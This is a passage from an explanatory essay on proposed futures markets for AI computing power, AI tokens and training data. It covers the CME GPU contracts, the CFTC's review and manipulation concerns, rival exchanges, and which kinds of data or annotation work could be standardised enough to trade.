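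The contracts would settle in cash against an index that Silicon Data publishes. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 H100s for March and buys 1,000 March contracts at $3.00 an hour. If the index settles at $3.40, the developer collects $292,000. That covers the higher rent if its own supplier has also raised the price by 40 cents. If the supplier has raised it by 60 cents, the developer must pay the remaining $146,000 itself.

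Such gaps are likely, because rents for the same chip differ widely. Westfield's *Just like gold and oil, we’ll soon be able to trade AI* cites median H100 prices from $1.40 to $4.27 an hour across 13 marketplaces, while neighbouring grades of Chicago wheat were much closer in price. Even identical chips can do different amounts of work, depending on how the owner has connected and configured them. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Silicon Data has a product that measures this performance, much as a grain inspector grades wheat, which could one day allow contracts with physical delivery.

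### Whose prices are in the index?

According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the indexes track hourly, on-demand rents at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. They leave out the hyperscalers, giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, considers this a strength because a handful of giants cannot set the price. Kutler reports in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (2026) that Wilson called the indexes "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and said they also draw on trades at Compute Exchange, Silicon Data's sister company. Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, and DRW has invested in Silicon Data.

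Leaving out the giants also makes the index less representative. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, believes that most of the money in this market moves through private agreements. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks whether a contract should settle on prices that the regulator may be unable to observe or verify. Citing Carlton's 1984 survey, it also doubts that computing power is yet fungible, standardised or liquid enough for such a contract.

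An index based on few trades is cheap to move. To use invented figures, suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that together gain $73,000 for every cent the index rises. If renting 100,000 GPU-hours at a dollar above the market price pushes the index up by ten cents, the trader spends an extra $100,000 and gains $730,000 on the contracts. The speculators who cornered wheat in 1868 had to buy the wheat and then get rid of it, but with cash settlement a manipulator only has to distort the trades used to calculate the index.

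Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the regulator that indexes built on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, added that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. Both objections appear in 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site. Bahou has a commercial interest, since his company has raised $45 million partly to build its own price indexes, as Srinivasan reports in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026), but that does not make his argument wrong.

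Ownership is a further worry. The Next Web notes that CME and several trading firms own shares in Silicon Data, so the exchange and some of its likely customers have a stake in the company that calculates the settlement price. Such stakes are common for commodity benchmarks, but they create the kind of conflict of interest that Chicago's merchants wanted to end when they stopped relying on inspectors employed by the elevators.

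### No trades before 2027

The CME contracts did not launch in October. On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). The public consultation closed on 20 October with more than 100 responses. On 4 November CME agreed to at least another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is therefore unlikely to start before early 2027.

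CME has several rivals. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans one set of futures on an index from the GPU marketplace Ornn and another on an index that combines computing with energy and network connections. Two smaller exchange companies, Nodal and Architect, are also seeking approval.

In July, while CME was still waiting for its contracts to be reviewed, the prediction market Kalshi published forward price curves for three Nvidia chips, based on contracts that people could trade on its own exchange. Bautzer reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026) that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, asked why his contracts faced a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar. Albergotti and Hoffman report in *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker over national security* (2026) that the administration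 ordered Kalshi to scrap an AI price tracker in September because of national security concerns. Chicago's reformers, who had fought to make grain stocks public, probably did not foresee that a government might want to keep a price private.

The exchanges also disagree about the unit. Bulusu reports in *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (2026) that Kalshi favours separate contracts for each chip over one universal unit. Separate contracts match each hedger's costs more closely but divide the traders among several small markets. Trading in each contract would also decline as its chip went out of use, whereas farmers harvested new No. 2 wheat every year.

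Computing futures may still succeed. Electricity futures exist even though most electricity, like an unused GPU-hour, cannot be stored and sold later. Many companies rent GPUs and many others rent them out, so both sides have price risk to hedge. The cash market is also very large. The CFTC cites an estimate that the AI computing in use is worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

### Tokens of use, not of training

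The Shanghai Futures Exchange is designing contracts on AI tokens, according to a Reuters report that Westfield summarises. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for its GPT-5.5 model. A company that runs a chatbot could use token futures to fix its costs in advance.

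These contracts would be at least as hard to standardise as the chip contracts. A million tokens from a weak model cannot replace a million from a strong one. The company that sells a model also sets its price, so it would decide the settlement price of a contract on that model alone. An index of several models would reduce this problem but would have to adjust for quality as models improve.

Token futures are easy to mistake for data futures because developers also measure training data in tokens. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the token at the bottom of their hierarchy of data units, below the record, the dataset, the corpus (a collection of datasets) and the stream. They say that it trades implicitly through the prices companies charge for using their models, but those are prices for running a model, and a developer can learn almost nothing from them about the price of a million tokens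 of medical text to train on.

### Data against the five conditions

The cash market for data is large in total but divided into small parts. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, had annual revenue of about $450 million, roughly a thousandth of even the low estimate for computing. Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, receives $16 million a year from OpenAI. A futures contract needs a large trade in one standard kind of data, so sales of magazine text and medical scans cannot be counted together.

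Data prices vary, but futures would often hedge the changes badly. Many licences fix a fee for several years. The greatest uncertainty over the price of licences for books and news is whether courts will require them. One ruling could multiply the price or cut it to almost nothing, and then it might hardly move for years. A bet on the ruling would hedge that risk more directly than a futures contract on an average licence fee.

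The hardest condition to meet is a standard unit. Nvidia makes the H100 chip in only a few versions, yet rental prices still vary widely. Data archives have no common design, and an archive's value depends on what data the buyer already holds. A seller who could choose which archive to deliver would pick the least useful one that met the contract's terms, as sellers of Ginnie Mae futures picked the cheapest security. Cash settlement would remove the seller's choice, but it would need a price index based on comparable sales, and most data sales are private.

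Data also has few buyers and sellers. A handful of AI laboratories account for many of the large purchases, and a famous archive has only one lawful seller. A laboratory about to sign a large licence would know before anyone else that the index was going to rise. Chicago's elevator operators profited from similar knowledge about grain stocks.

Buyers of existing data can easily protect themselves against a price rise without futures by buying early. Suppose a developer expects to need 10,000 hours of video a year from now and can license it today at $2 a minute. The licence would cost $1.2 million, and borrowing that sum for a year at 5 per cent would cost another $60,000. Storing the files would add little. Futures would have to remove the same risk more cheaply. Buying early was harder for a miller, because storing grain took space in an elevator and next year's crop did not exist yet.

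| Kind of data | Possible unit | Who might hedge | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and news archives | A year's licence per title | Publishers and AI developers | Titles are not interchangeable |
| Stock images and video | A thousand images, or an hour of footage | Picture agencies and AI developers | Buyers can stock up now |
| New expert-made data | A task that meets a set specification | Data vendors | Each laboratory wants something different |
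| Annotation (labelling data) | An hour of a qualified person's work | Data vendors | Few natural traders on the other side |
| Live feeds | A month's access | Subscribers | One owner sets each price |

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas do not include futures among the proposals they list for data. Vana and Ocean Protocol tokens are traded, but buyers receive them at once, so these are spot sales. An exchange could list futures on such a token, but they would hedge the token's price, which might depend more on enthusiasm for cryptocurrency than on what AI developers pay for data.

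### Data that does not exist yet

Buyers can't obtain data early if nobody has made it yet, so new data is a better candidate for futures than archives are. Developers already order new data in advance. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe "commissioning", in which a buyer pays for data made to its specification, usually at an hourly rate for the experts plus a fee for the platform that organises them. If the parties fix the total price at the start, this is a forward sale, much like the to-arrive contracts that Chicago's merchants signed for wheat still on its way.

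To-arrive contracts became futures after merchants agreed on grades. An exchange could try the same with expert data by publishing a specification. One contract might cover 100 new graduate-level chemistry problems with worked solutions, and an independent panel would have to accept them. The seller would also have to promise that nobody else had received them, since otherwise it could settle every contract with copies of the same 100 problems.

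It's harder to see why a laboratory would want futures contracts for standard sets of data. Laboratories commission data to fix particular weaknesses in their own models, and they keep those weaknesses secret, so a standard set might not suit any of them very well. A speculator who held a contract for 100 problems until it expired would own the problems and have to find a laboratory that had not already bought something similar. Demand could also vanish once models mastered that kind of problem.

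Live feeds, such as traffic counts or market prices, cannot be bought in advance either. A subscriber needs new data every day, so a month's access resembles a month's electricity or GPU rental. The price is a problem, though, because each feed usually has one owner, who could change the subscription fee just before a contract settled. The CFTC raised the same concern about GPU providers, whose advertised rates feed into some indexes. Where several companies sell nearly identical feeds, settling on their average price would be safer. But a subscriber with a fixed annual fee has little to hedge until renewal.

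Annotation work probably comes closest to having a usable unit. Vendors such as Scale AI pay people to label and check data. An index could record the average hourly rate for a specific type of worker, such as a qualified lawyer who writes and reviews training examples. The output of an hour's work varies, but an hourly rate at least means the same thing to every buyer.

Suppose a vendor agrees in October to deliver 10,000 legal problems in March for $200 each. Each takes a lawyer an hour and a half, at $100 an hour, so the vendor expects to make $500,000 before other costs. If the rate rises to $120, that falls to $200,000. Had the vendor bought futures on 15,000 lawyer-hours at $100, it would have gained $300,000 and been back where it started. (All these figures are invented.)

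The natural sellers of those futures are the lawyers, who lose when rates fall, but few people who do occasional annotation work would open a futures account to protect their pay. Speculators could take their place if the market were large enough to make studying it worthwhile. The index would also have to rely on vendors' payment records, which vendors have good commercial reasons to keep private, and competition authorities might object to rivals sharing information about pay. Even a successful contract would mainly hedge the cost of skilled labour, and the price of the finished data could still change independently.
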